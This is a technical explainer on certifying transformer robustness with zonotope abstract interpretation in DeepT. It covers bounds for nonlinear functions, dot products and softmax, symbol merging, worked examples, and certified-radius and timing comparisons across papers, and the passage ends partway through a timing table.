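The right-hand side contains exactly the images of the points in the original shape, so the step adds no error. This applies to the projections to queries, keys and values, the linear parts of the feed-forward network, average pooling, and layer normalization without the division by the standard deviation. Bonaert and colleagues also apply sums, subtractions and scalings to the zonotope without approximation.

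Residual addition works the same way. The verifier writes the layer's input and the output of its attention or feed-forward block over the same symbols, giving the input a zero coefficient for any symbol introduced inside the block, and adds the two forms term by term. For example, if the input is $x_1=1+0.3\varphi_1$ and the block returns $-0.5-0.15\varphi_1+0.1\varepsilon_1$, their sum is $0.5+0.15\varphi_1+0.1\varepsilon_1$, which lies in $[0.25,0.75]$. Adding the two ranges as intervals would give $[-0.05,1.05]$. The addition keeps the error $0.1\varepsilon_1$ from inside the block but does not enlarge it.

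### Functions of one number

A nonlinear function takes the shape outside the family, so the verifier replaces the function by a line with a margin of error around it:

$$y=\lambda x+\mu+\beta\varepsilon_{\text{new}}.$$

The new symbol $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$ stands for the unknown distance between the function and the line. To find $\mu$ and $\beta$, the verifier first computes the range $[l,u]$ of $x$ from the formula above. If $f(x)-\lambda x$ stays between $m$ and $M$ on that range, then

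$$\mu=\frac{M+m}{2},\qquad \beta=\frac{M-m}{2}.$$

Any slope $\lambda$ gives a sound rule, because for every $x$ some value of $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$ reproduces $f(x)$. The slope affects only the precision, and $\lambda=0$ would reduce the rule to an interval. The software library boundlab stores its zonotope rules in this form, as slopes, a bias and error coefficients. The usual choices are as follows, where $\tau$ is a small positive constant such as 0.01:

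| Function | Slope $\lambda$ | Smallest $f(x)-\lambda x$ | Largest $f(x)-\lambda x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $l<0<u$ | $\frac{u}{u-l}$ | $0$ | $-\lambda l$ |
| $\tanh(x)$ | $\min(1-\tanh^2 l,\ 1-\tanh^2 u)$ | $\tanh l-\lambda l$ | $\tanh u-\lambda u$ |
| $e^x$ | $e^t$, with $t=\min\left(\ln\frac{e^u-e^l}{u-l},\ l+1-\tau\right)$ | $e^t(1-t)$ | $e^u-\lambda u$ |
| $1/x$, $l>0$ | $-\frac{1}{t^2}$, with $t=\max\left(\sqrt{lu},\ \frac u2+\tau\right)$ | $\frac2t$ | $\frac1l-\lambda l$ |

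For ReLU, the offset and the error coefficient are equal, $\mu=\beta=-\lambda l/2$. If the input range does not cross zero, ReLU is linear there and needs no new symbol, as in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026). The smooth functions always need a new symbol. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) makes this point about the sigmoid, whose graph has no straight part.

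The ReLU and tanh rules come from DeepZ, the zonotope verifier of Singh and colleagues. The tanh rule sets $\lambda$ to the curve's smallest slope on the range, so $\tanh(x)-\lambda x$ never decreases and its extremes lie at the endpoints. Other choices are possible, and *RNN-Guard* (2023), which applies zonotopes to recurrent networks, mentions several rules for tanh.

The rules for the exponential and the reciprocal again use the line through the endpoints and a tangent, but the tangent is now normally parallel to that line. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* credits Bonaert and colleagues with observing that, for the exponential, parallel lines minimize the area between the bounds. On $[0,1]$ the slope is $e-1\approx1.718$, and the rule gives $e^x=1.718x+0.894+0.106\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$.

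The limit $l+1-\tau$ keeps the lower line for the exponential positive, as the cap on the tangent point does in linear bound propagation. With $\tau=0.01$, the limit takes effect when the range is longer than about 1.74. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) reports that, on wide sets of scores, the computed range of the denominator includes zero, and presents this as a structural flaw in combining exponentials with a reciprocal. Using the limit avoids this problem but makes the upper line looser. The second term in the formula for $1/x$ likewise keeps the computed reciprocal positive.

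### What parallel lines cost, and what shared errors gain

In a zonotope, the upper and lower lines around a function must be parallel, because the error term has the same size for every $x$. CROWN's lines can have different slopes. For a ReLU with input range $[-1,3]$, the zonotope rule is $y=0.75x+0.375+0.375\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$. Its lower line is $0.75x$, which falls to $-0.75$ at $x=-1$, although ReLU never returns a negative number. The zonotope's lines enclose an area of 3, while CROWN's enclose an area of 2. In general, the zonotope's area is $u|l|$ and CROWN's is $\min(u,|l|)\,(u-l)/2$, so CROWN's area is never larger than the zonotope's and never less than half of it.

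The zonotope can make up for this once the network combines several neurons. Recall the small network in which $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x\in[-1,1]$, followed by $y_1=h+x$, $y_2=h-x$ and the output $y_1-y_2=2x$. Forward linear bounds gave $[-3,2]$ instead of the true range $[-2,2]$. With $x=\varepsilon_1$, the zonotope rule gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
h&=0.25+0.5\varepsilon_1+0.25\varepsilon_2,\\
y_1&=0.25+1.5\varepsilon_1+0.25\varepsilon_2,\\
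y_2&=0.25-0.5\varepsilon_1+0.25\varepsilon_2.
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting $y_2$ from $y_1$ leaves exactly $2\varepsilon_1$. The approximation error of the ReLU, $0.25\varepsilon_2$, appears in both values with the same coefficient and disappears.

### Why the symbols multiply

This cancellation requires the verifier to keep a symbol for every error, and affine steps never remove symbols. For a 32-word sentence in a network of width 256 with a feed-forward width of 512, the ReLUs of a single layer can add $32\times512=16{,}384$ symbols, and the products and softmax in attention add more. The next layer receives $32\times256=8{,}192$ values, each with a coefficient for every symbol. The coefficients for those ReLU symbols alone come to 134 million numbers, or about half a gigabyte in single precision.

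*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* notes that an operation on $d$ values with $m$ symbols takes time at least proportional to $md$. If each layer adds a similar number of symbols, later layers take longer than earlier ones, and the total time grows at least with the square of the depth. Forward linear bounds avoid this growth because their size depends on the number of perturbed coordinates, which stays the same from layer to layer.

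### Merging symbols into a box

DeepT therefore limits the number of $\varepsilon$ symbols. The reduction ranks them by the total of their absolute coefficients,

$$s_j=\sum_k|B_{kj}|,$$

and keeps those with the largest totals. For each value $x_k$, it replaces all the remaining terms by a single new symbol $\eta_k$ with the coefficient

$$b_k=\sum_{j\in D}|B_{kj}|,$$

where $D$ is the set of discarded symbols. The new shape is the sum of a smaller zonotope and a box. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same combination as a domain of its own, and *PaRoT* (2020) calls the conversion into a box "decorrelation".

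The replacement is sound because the discarded terms of $x_k$ cannot add up to more than $b_k$ in absolute value. It also leaves the range of each value unchanged, but precision can be lost when a later step combines values. For example, if $x_1=0.2\varepsilon_1$ and $x_2=0.2\varepsilon_1$, their difference is 0. After the replacement they become $0.2\eta_1$ and $0.2\eta_2$, and the computed difference ranges over $[-0.4,0.4]$.

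The ranking follows from a bound on this loss. For a later weighted sum with weights $w$, merging increases the half-width of the computed range by at most

$$\max_k|w_k|\sum_{j\in D}s_j.$$

Discarding the symbols with the smallest totals minimizes this worst case. It can still discard the wrong symbols for a particular margin, because the totals don't reflect which values matter to the prediction. PyRAT, a verifier for general neural networks, can use other criteria to choose which symbols to merge.

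The reduction also can't shrink the number of symbols indefinitely, because it gives each of the $d$ values a new one. Keeping $k$ old symbols therefore leaves up to $k+d$. The new symbols' coefficients initially form a diagonal matrix, which takes only $d$ numbers to store, but the next affine map that mixes the values fills in its columns.

### Why the input symbols remain

DeepT does not merge the $\varphi$ symbols. Their number does not grow, since nonlinear steps add only $\varepsilon$ symbols. A single perturbed word of width 256, for example, has 256 $\varphi$ symbols at every depth. Merging them would also discard the joint norm constraint. In the example with $x_1=1+0.3\varphi_1$ and $x_2=2+0.4\varphi_2$, replacing $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ with separate box symbols would widen the range of the difference from $[-1.5,-0.5]$ to $[-1.7,-0.3]$, a loss of precision that the Multi-norm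 Zonotope is meant to prevent.

The $\varphi$ symbols also tie every later value to the perturbation. *A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions* (2009) similarly separates symbols that express dependence on a program's inputs from symbols that do not. In one of its examples, one zonotope lies strictly inside another but has lost the relation to the input, so a smaller zonotope is not necessarily more useful. When the relation is kept, one can substitute the value of $\varphi$ for a particular perturbation and add the result to the center, much as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* fixes selected symbols. For an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ ball, the remaining width comes entirely from approximation, because the network returns a single output for each input.

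## How does DeepT carry that set through attention?

Attention multiplies queries by keys and softmax weights by values, and a zonotope can't represent these products exactly. Polynomial zonotopes can, as *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) points out, because they allow products of noise symbols as terms, but each multiplication can then square the number of terms. DeepT keeps the linear form and encloses the nonlinear parts. Bonaert and colleagues gave it new abstract transformers for the dot product and the softmax. The dot-product transformer has two versions, DeepT-Fast and DeepT-Precise. The bounds below follow from the definition of the domain, and an implementation may group the terms differently.

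### Multiplying two zonotopes

Let $x$ and $y$ be two vectors of length $d$, such as a query and a key, written over the same symbols:

$$x=c+A\varphi+B\varepsilon,\qquad y=c'+A'\varphi+B'\varepsilon.$$

Multiplying them term by term gives

$$x\cdot y=c\cdot c'+(c^\top A'+c'^\top A)\varphi+(c^\top B'+c'^\top B)\varepsilon+R,$$

$$R=(A\varphi+B\varepsilon)\cdot(A'\varphi+B'\varepsilon).$$

Everything before $R$ is already a Multi-norm Zonotope and involves no approximation. The remainder $R$ contains the products of two symbols: $\varphi$ with $\varphi$, $\varphi$ with $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$. The verifier computes numbers $L$ and $U$ with $L\le R\le U$ and replaces the remainder by

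$$\frac{L+U}{2}+\frac{U-L}{2}\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}.$$

This is sound because, for every input, some value of $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$ reproduces $R$. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) splits the dot product the same way for zonotopes with extra linear constraints.

If one factor is fixed, $R$ is zero and the product is exact. The two versions of DeepT differ only in how they bound $R$ when both factors vary.

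A product of two single numbers shows the difference. Let $x=1+0.5\varepsilon$ and $y=2-0.5\varepsilon$. Then

$$xy=2+0.5\varepsilon-0.25\varepsilon^2.$$

| Method | Range used for $-0.25\varepsilon^2$ | Range of $xy$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | | $[1.25,\ 2.25]$ |
| DeepT-Precise | $[-0.25,\ 0]$ | $[1.25,\ 2.5]$ |
| DeepT-Fast | $[-0.25,\ 0.25]$ | $[1.25,\ 2.75]$ |
| Intervals | | $[0.75,\ 3.75]$ |

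Interval arithmetic multiplies $[0.5,1.5]$ by $[1.5,2.5]$ as if both factors could be large at once, although $y$ falls whenever $x$ rises. Both zonotope rules keep that relation in the linear part. The planes Shi and colleagues chose would give $[1.25,3.25]$ here, while their alternative pair of planes happens to give the exact range.

### DeepT-Fast: the dual norm applied twice

Each of the four parts of $R$ has the form

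$$(V\xi)\cdot(W\zeta)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}(v_k\cdot\xi)(w_k\cdot\zeta),$$

where $\xi$ and $\zeta$ each stand for $\varphi$ or $\varepsilon$, and $v_k$ and $w_k$ are the rows of their coefficient matrices. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the dual norms for $\xi$ and $\zeta$: the dual of $p$ for $\varphi$, and 1 for $\varepsilon$.

The dual-norm formula first bounds each factor $v_k\cdot\xi$ by $\|v_k\|_{q_1}$ in absolute value. What remains is a linear function of $\zeta$. Its coefficients are no larger than the entries of $\sum_k\|v_k\|_{q_1}|w_k|$, where $|w_k|$ is the row $w_k$ with every entry made positive. A second use of the formula then gives

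$$|(V\xi)\cdot(W\zeta)|\ \le\ \Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{d}\|v_k\|_{q_1}\,|w_k|\Big\|_{q_2}.$$

DeepT-Fast adds up these bounds for the four parts. The total is $U$, and $L$ is $-U$.

For the mixed parts, the result depends on whether the $\varphi$ or the $\varepsilon$ factors are bounded first. For $\varphi_1\varepsilon_1+\varphi_2\varepsilon_2$ with $p=2$, starting with $\varphi$ gives $1+1=2$, while starting with $\varepsilon$ gives the true maximum, $\|(1,1)\|_2\approx1.41$. By the triangle inequality, starting with $\varepsilon$ never gives a looser bound.

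The fast bound loses precision because it discards every sign. It treats $\varepsilon_1\cdot\varepsilon_1$ like a product of two unrelated symbols, as in the table above, and does not account for cancellation between coordinates. For example, if $x=(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_1)$ and $y=(\varepsilon_2,-\varepsilon_2)$, the dot product is always $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2=0$, but the fast bound is $[-2,2]$.

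### DeepT-Precise: squares and pairs

DeepT-Precise treats the $\varepsilon$-$\varepsilon$ part separately and keeps the fast bound for every part that involves $\varphi$. It first computes the matrix $M=B^\top B'$, whose entry $M_{ij}$ is the total coefficient of $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ over all $d$ coordinates. Then

$$(B\varepsilon)\cdot(B'\varepsilon)=\sum_j M_{jj}\,\varepsilon_j^2+\sum_{i<j}(M_{ij}+M_{ji})\,\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j.$$

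A square $\varepsilon_j^2$ lies in $[0,1]$, and a product of two different symbols lies in $[-1,1]$. The limits for this part are therefore

$$L=\sum_j\min(0,M_{jj})-\sum_{i<j}|M_{ij}+M_{ji}|,\qquad U=\sum_j\max(0,M_{jj})+\sum_{i<j}|M_{ij}+M_{ji}|.$$

Because $M$ adds the coordinates before taking absolute values, the example with $(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_1)$ and $(\varepsilon_2,-\varepsilon_2)$ now gives exactly 0. These limits are never looser than the fast ones for the same zonotopes.

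They are still not exact. In the first example, reaching the maximum of 2.5 would require the same $\varepsilon$ to be 1 in the linear term and 0 in the square. Products of different symbols also constrain each other, but DeepT-Precise bounds them separately. For $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_2\varepsilon_3-\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_3$, it gets an upper bound of 3, although the expression never exceeds 1.

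### What each version costs

Let $m_\varphi$ and $m_\varepsilon$ be the numbers of $\varphi$ and $\varepsilon$ symbols. For one dot product, DeepT-Fast needs $O(d(m_\varphi+m_\varepsilon))$ operations, the same order as the linear part. DeepT-Precise needs an additional $O(d\,m_\varepsilon^2)$ operations for the matrix $M$.

With 10,000 $\varepsilon$ symbols and heads of width 64, a single pass over the coefficients takes 640,000 multiplications per score, while computing $M$ takes 6.4 billion. A 32-word sentence with four heads has 4,096 scores in each layer. Each score has its own $M$ with 100 million entries, but a program can compute it in blocks and keep only the running totals.

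The precise version therefore depends heavily on merging symbols beforehand. Halving $m_\varepsilon$ makes the matrix a quarter of the size, but merging loses correlations. For the same time or memory, the fast rule with many symbols may be tighter than the precise rule with few.

### The softmax as a function of differences

Shi and colleagues bound the exponential in the numerator and the reciprocal of the denominator, then multiply them. DeepT avoids that last product. Dividing the numerator and denominator of a softmax weight by $\exp(s_i)$ gives

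$$\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j)}=\frac{1}{\sum_j\exp(s_j-s_i)}.$$

The verifier subtracts the scores from one another, applies the exponential, adds the results and takes one reciprocal. Subtraction is exact in a zonotope, so any change that affects two scores equally cancels out before the first nonlinear step.

Suppose a query has two keys with scores $s_1=1+\varepsilon$ and $s_2=\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ lies in $[-1,1]$. The difference $s_2-s_1$ is always $-1$, so the first key's weight is always $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx0.731$. Separate intervals for the scores, $[0,2]$ and $[-1,1]$, don't preserve this fixed difference. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains that when scores range independently, a softmax weight is largest when its own score is at its maximum and all others are at their minimum, and smallest in the reverse case. The first key's weight then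 ranges from 0.269 to 0.953, so even the best possible softmax rule can't recover 0.731 from these intervals.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* also starts from exact score differences, but uses the logistic function and a smooth function related to ReLU instead of the exponential and reciprocal. DeepT had a sound treatment of softmax on sets in 2021, although the Chebyshev paper claims that the literature had none.

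Zhang, Shen and colleagues, in *GaLileo* (2024), object that DeepT and the method of Shi and colleagues both split the softmax into functions of one number and neglect the dependencies among its inputs. This is only partly right for DeepT, because the differences preserve linear dependencies, as the example shows. But the verifier then approximates each exponential over its own range, without considering which values the others can take at the same time.

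Cancellation is also incomplete when the scores contain errors. Each score has its own symbol for the quadratic remainder of its dot product, so when the verifier subtracts one score from another, their errors add up, even though both scores came from the same query.

The difference form needs $32\times31=992$ exponentials for a row of 32 scores, compared with 32 in the usual form, because each weight has its own set of differences. Each exponential has an approximation error, but the errors for one weight occur only in that weight's denominator, so the verifier can merge them and the reciprocal's error into one symbol per weight without losing precision.

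### Why the exponential and reciprocal must stay positive

As with linear bounds, the computed denominator must stay positive. In the difference form, the true denominator is always at least 1, because the term with $j=i$ is $\exp(0)=1$ and the others are positive. However, its computed lower bound can still be negative.

If a score difference ranges over $[-1,1]$, the two parallel lines that enclose the exponential with the smallest area between them include a lower line that falls to $-0.19$ at the left end, where the true value is 0.37. With six other keys, the computed denominator can then be as low as $1-6\times0.19=-0.14$. Limiting the tangent point to at most $l+1-\tau$ prevents this by keeping the lower line positive. With $\tau=0.01$, the lower line ends at 0.01 instead of $-0.19$. The upper line also becomes flatter, which raises its value at the left end from 0.37 to 0.74.

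The tangent point for the reciprocal is also limited, in this case to rule out negative attention weights. A tangent to $1/x$ at $t$ has the value $(2t-u)/t^2$ at the right end $u$, which is positive only if $t>u/2$. If the denominator ranges over $[1,5]$, the tangent with the smallest area touches the curve at $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ and reaches $-0.11$ at the right end. That bound would be sound, but it would allow negative attention weights in later steps. The limit takes effect when the largest computed denominator is about four times the smallest. Winninger and colleagues derive the same thresholds, $l+1$ for the exponential and $u/2$ for the reciprocal.

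With both limits in place, every computed weight lies between 0 and 1. The weights cannot exceed 1 because the upper line for the reciprocal equals $1/l$ at the left end, and $l$ is at least 1 when all the exponentials are positive.

### Using the fact that the weights sum to one

The true weights in a row always add up to 1, but the verifier computes each weight separately, so their zonotopes may add up to something else. Consider two weights:

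$$w_1=0.60+0.10\varepsilon_1+0.05\varepsilon_2,\qquad w_2=0.45-0.10\varepsilon_1+0.05\varepsilon_3.$$

Their sum is $1.05+0.05\varepsilon_2+0.05\varepsilon_3$, which ranges over $[0.95,1.15]$. If both value vectors had a fixed entry of 10, the true average would be 10, but these weights allow anything from 9.5 to 11.5.

DeepT's refinement uses the missing equation to narrow the ranges of the noise symbols. Setting the sum to 1 gives $\varepsilon_2=-1-\varepsilon_3$. Since $\varepsilon_3$ lies in $[-1,1]$, $\varepsilon_2$ must lie in $[-2,0]$. It was already limited to $[-1,1]$, so it must lie in $[-1,0]$. The same argument limits $\varepsilon_3$ to $[-1,0]$.

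In general, let the sum of the weights minus 1 be $c_0+\alpha\cdot\varphi+\beta\cdot\varepsilon$. Setting this to zero and solving for a symbol with $\beta_j\neq0$ gives

$$\varepsilon_j\in\left[\frac{-c_0}{\beta_j}-\frac{\rho_j}{|\beta_j|},\ \frac{-c_0}{\beta_j}+\frac{\rho_j}{|\beta_j|}\right]\cap[-1,1],\qquad \rho_j=\|\alpha\|_q+\sum_{i\neq j}|\beta_i|.$$

Winninger and colleagues use the same kind of bound, without the $\varphi$ term, to find symbols that they can remove.

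If the new range is $[a_j,b_j]$, the verifier restores the standard form by substituting

$$\varepsilon_j=\frac{a_j+b_j}{2}+\frac{b_j-a_j}{2}\,\varepsilon_j',\qquad \varepsilon_j'\in[-1,1].$$

In the example, this gives

$$w_1=0.575+0.10\varepsilon_1+0.025\varepsilon_2',\qquad w_2=0.425-0.10\varepsilon_1+0.025\varepsilon_3'.$$

The upper limit of $w_1$ drops from 0.75 to 0.70, and that of $w_2$ from 0.60 to 0.55. The average of the two entries of 10 now lies in $[9.5,10.5]$.

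The refinement is sound because it never removes an assignment of symbol values that reproduces a real computation. For any embedding in the region, some single assignment reproduces all the numbers that the network computes from it, including its attention weights. Those weights add up to 1, so the assignment satisfies the equation, and narrowing removes only assignments that violate the equation.

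The verifier must make the substitution in every value that contains the symbol, including the value vectors and the layer's input, which the residual connection adds back later. If it changed $\varepsilon_j$ only in the weights and treated it as the same symbol elsewhere, the result could be unsound. The verifier can't rescale the $\varphi$ symbols this way, because cutting a slice off an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ ball leaves a shape that the domain can't represent.

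The idea comes from program analysis. In *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (2010), a program tests whether a value is non-negative, and the analysis then adds that condition as a constraint on the noise symbols. One of its examples also shows how such a step can fail to help. There the condition is

$$32.5+45\varepsilon_1+12.5\varepsilon_2\ge0.$$

When $\varepsilon_2=1$, this requires only $\varepsilon_1\ge-1$, which was already known. The condition rules out some pairs of values without narrowing the range of either symbol.

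Narrowing therefore uses only part of the information in an equation. In the example with two weights, replacing $\varepsilon_2$ by $-1-\varepsilon_3$ gives $w_1=0.55+0.10\varepsilon_1-0.05\varepsilon_3$. The two weights then add to exactly 1, so the weighted average of the two entries of 10 is exactly 10. More generally, the sum of the weights minus 1 is zero in every real computation, so a verifier may add any multiple of it to any value, and can choose the multiple that makes the remaining coefficients small.

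### One attention layer in order

A small attention layer shows how the steps fit together. The input sentence has two words, each with a one-dimensional embedding. The first embedding is $1+0.2\varepsilon_1$, and the second is fixed at 0.5. All the learned matrices equal 1, and the scores need no scaling. The following steps use DeepT-Precise to trace the output at the first position, with coefficients rounded.

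1. **Projections.** The query, key and value of the first word are all $1+0.2\varepsilon_1$. The second word's key and value are 0.5. These maps are linear, so no precision is lost.

2. **Scores.** The first score is $(1+0.2\varepsilon_1)^2$, which becomes $s_1=1.02+0.4\varepsilon_1+0.02\varepsilon_2$. The new symbol $\varepsilon_2$ stands for the square, which is no longer tied to $\varepsilon_1$. The second score has a fixed factor, so $s_2=0.5+0.1\varepsilon_1$ is exact.

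3. **Differences.** Subtraction adds no error and gives $s_2-s_1=-0.52-0.3\varepsilon_1-0.02\varepsilon_2$. Its computed range is $[-0.84,-0.20]$, while the true range is $[-0.84,-0.24]$. The other weight uses the negative of this difference.

4. **Exponentials and reciprocals.** Each curve is replaced by a line plus an error. After merging the errors for each weight into one symbol, $\eta_1$ or $\eta_2$, the verifier has

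$$
\begin{aligned}
w_1&=0.626+0.071\varepsilon_1+0.005\varepsilon_2+0.011\eta_1,\\
w_2&=0.376-0.073\varepsilon_1-0.005\varepsilon_2+0.015\eta_2.
\end{aligned}
$$

5. **Sum to one.** The centers add up to 1.002. The equation narrows $\eta_2$ to $[-0.99,0.68]$ and lowers the upper limit of $w_2$ from 0.469 to 0.464. It doesn't narrow any other symbol.

6. **Weighted values.** The output is $w_1(1+0.2\varepsilon_1)+0.5w_2$. Its first product has varying factors on both sides, so the verifier encloses another quadratic remainder and adds a symbol for it. The output's computed range is $[0.630,1.011]$.

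7. **Residual addition.** Adding the first word's embedding is exact and gives $[1.430,2.211]$. The true range is $[1.468,2.189]$.

Before the residual addition, the true range of the output is $[0.668,0.989]$, so DeepT's range is 19% wider. Interval arithmetic would give $[0.539,1.132]$, even with the tightest softmax bounds possible when each score has a separate range. The error symbols add 0.030 to the half-width of DeepT's range, with 0.018 from the softmax, 0.010 from the product with the values and 0.002 from the score. In a head of width 64, each score would instead include quadratic remainders from 64 products.

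## What happens to certified radius, time and memory as the network gets deeper and wider?

In the small attention layer traced above, DeepT's range for the attention output was 19% wider than the true range. A second layer would start from this wider range. If every coefficient in a query and a key is 19% too large, the quadratic remainder of their product is about 42% too large, because each of its terms multiplies two coefficients. Wider score ranges also loosen the linear bounds on the exponential and the reciprocal.

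When the accumulated error is too large to certify a region, the binary search for the certified radius tries a smaller $\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ halves the linear terms in the first layer and divides the quadratic remainders by about four. The accumulated error therefore drops below the margin by which the network classifies the original sentence once $\epsilon$ is small enough. A deeper network usually needs a smaller $\epsilon$ for this to happen.

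Intervals lose precision with depth even when every layer is linear. Suppose each layer rotates a square by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the original. If the verifier passes that box to the next layer, the width grows by another factor of $\sqrt2$. After twelve layers the box is 64 times too wide, because the true set has rotated back to the original square. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) calls this the wrapping effect and reports that interval widths in normally trained networks grow exponentially with the number of layers.

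Linear steps transform a zonotope exactly, so they cause no wrapping. But when DeepT merges its smallest noise symbols, that part of the shape becomes an axis-aligned box, which later merges can enclose in another, looser box. A tighter limit on the number of symbols saves memory but causes more of this wrapping.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) passed a zonotope-type shape through a synthetic four-layer transformer one layer at a time, and this method failed in every multi-layer test. Its alternative linearizes all the earlier layers at once around the original input, so the number of symbols no longer depends on depth. This recovered all the failed cases, but it estimates the linearization error from 30 perturbed points. The error may be larger between those points, so the result is not a proof in the sense used here.

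### Radii at one, two and three layers

Huang and colleagues provide a recent series of results for linear bounds. They trained networks with the same layer sizes as Shi and colleagues and took 20 correctly classified sentences from each dataset. They perturbed one word at a time, which gave 60 sentence-and-position pairs on Yelp and 50 on SST. The table gives the average certified radii for their baseline, which uses the product planes of Shi and colleagues.

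| Data and layers | Accuracy | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 91.84% | 1.1559 | 0.3065 | 0.0262 |
| Yelp, 2 | 91.89% | 1.0807 | 0.2109 | 0.0164 |
| Yelp, 3 | 92.02% | 0.6528 | 0.1300 | 0.0103 |
| SST, 1 | 83.94% | 2.8586 | 0.4657 | 0.0346 |
| SST, 2 | 84.06% | 2.0560 | 0.3291 | 0.0244 |
| SST, 3 | 84.61% | 1.5051 | 0.2706 | 0.0204 |

From one layer to three, the $\ell_2$ radius falls by 58% on Yelp and 42% on SST, while accuracy rises slightly. In $\ell_1$ on Yelp, adding the second layer reduces the radius by 7% and adding the third reduces it by another 40%. On SST, the second layer reduces the radius more than the third does in every norm. Because the decline is so uneven, three depths are too few to predict the radius at six or twelve layers.

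In the 2020 paper, Shi and colleagues certified an average $\ell_2$ radius on Yelp of 0.483 at one layer and 0.072 at three, a fall by a factor of 6.7, compared with 2.4 in the newer series. Part of the difference may come from the verifier, because Huang and colleagues describe backward propagation all the way to the input, whereas the main 2020 method stops at attention layers. But backward bounds tend to be tighter, so this cannot explain why the newer one-layer radius is more than a third smaller. The trained networks and the chosen sentences must also matter a good deal, so radii from different papers don't give a reliable ranking of methods.

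The certified radius may shrink with depth because the bounds get looser or because the deeper network changes its prediction closer to the original sentence. Attacking the same words in both networks can help distinguish these causes. If an attack changes the three-layer network's prediction at a distance that the verifier certified for the one-layer network, the deeper network is certainly more fragile at that word. If the smallest distance at which the attack succeeds stays about the same while the certified radius shrinks, looser bounds are the more likely cause, although a stronger attack might succeed at a smaller distance.

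When Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN, they reported both the certified radius and the radius at which attacks succeeded. For a feed-forward network that recognizes handwritten digits, with two layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified $\ell_2$ radius against the second most likely class was 0.501, and attacks succeeded at an average radius of 1.187. The average true radius lies between these numbers, so the average certified radius is too small by a factor of at most 2.4. The factor is at most 3.2 in $\ell_1$ and 3.5 in $\ell_\infty$.

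For transformers, the closest counterpart is the word search by Shi and colleagues. The distances it found were nearly constant, which already suggested that looser bounds were the main cause. A gradient attack on the embeddings would be a stronger check.

Greater width can also loosen the bounds. An attention score is the sum of one product per query coordinate, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If every coordinate keeps the same range as the head width $d_k$ grows, the total gap between the products and the planes that bound them grows in proportion to $d_k$, so the error after division grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d_k}$. Doubling the head width then makes the error in each score about 41% larger. In a trained network, the ranges may shrink as the width grows, which would reduce this effect.

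### What the factor of 28 can mean

Bonaert and colleagues state in the DeepT abstract that their average certified radii are 28 times larger than the state of the art, but they don't specify the baseline, depth or norm there. The baseline is probably CROWN-BaF, the mixed scheme of Shi and colleagues, which also appears in the published code for DeepT's experiments.

A sound verifier cannot certify a radius larger than the distance to a successful attack, which limits where such a factor is possible. On the 2020 SST networks, even a perfect verifier would increase the average radius by less than a factor of eight in any norm. On the three-layer Yelp network, the attack distances allowed a factor of 28 in $\ell_1$ and, barely, in $\ell_\infty$, but not in $\ell_2$.

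A factor of 28 therefore requires a network on which the baseline is already very loose, most likely a deeper one than those of 2020, so it is not a general measure of how much tighter DeepT is. A modest advantage per layer is enough to produce it. If one verifier keeps 32% more of the radius than another at every layer, its certified radius is 2.3 times as large after three layers and 28 times as large after twelve.

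Later papers appear to disagree about DeepT's precision. In their paper on GaLileo, Zhang and colleagues write that earlier work found DeepT more precise but slower than CROWN-BaF. Huang and colleagues write that DeepT's verification results are no better than those of the backward propagation of Shi and colleagues, but that DeepT is notably more efficient.

The two statements are compatible if the first refers to the mixed scheme and the second to pure backward propagation. On this reading, the mixed scheme is the fastest and loosest of the three methods, DeepT is second in speed, and pure backward propagation is the slowest and at least as tight as DeepT. If Huang and colleagues meant the mixed scheme, their remark contradicts both the GaLileo paper and Bonaert and colleagues.

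On this reading, DeepT certifies radii 28 times as large as the mixed scheme's but no larger than those from pure backward propagation, so pure backward propagation must certify radii at least 28 times as large as the mixed scheme's on the same networks. The 2020 measurements do not confirm such a gap. On small networks, the average radii from the two methods were within 0.2% of each other. A gap of this size is possible because the mixed scheme loses some cancellation at every attention layer, but the near-tie of 2020 would then not carry over to the networks behind the 28-fold figure.

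Liu et al. and Huang et al. both call the method of Shi et al. the state of the art, but Huang et al. say this only about how it handles products inside attention, the part that their own method changes. Using linear bounds as the baseline lets Huang et al. isolate the effect of their new planes, but it does not show that linear bounds are better than DeepT overall.

### Time

On three-layer networks, the baseline of Huang and colleagues takes up to 21 seconds to check one word at one radius. The binary search needs about 15 such checks, so finding one certified radius can take more than five minutes. The 60 Yelp cases would take just over five hours in one norm if every check took the maximum time.

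In *Faith*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2022) measured how the verifier of Shi and colleagues slows down as networks get deeper. The networks have a width of 128 and four attention heads, and the sentences come from SST. The first row of times below is for the existing PyTorch implementation, and the second is for Feng, Tang and colleagues' faster version. Both ran on an NVIDIA A100 graphics card.

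| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, seconds | 9.1 | 18 | 25 | 28 | 31 | 37 |
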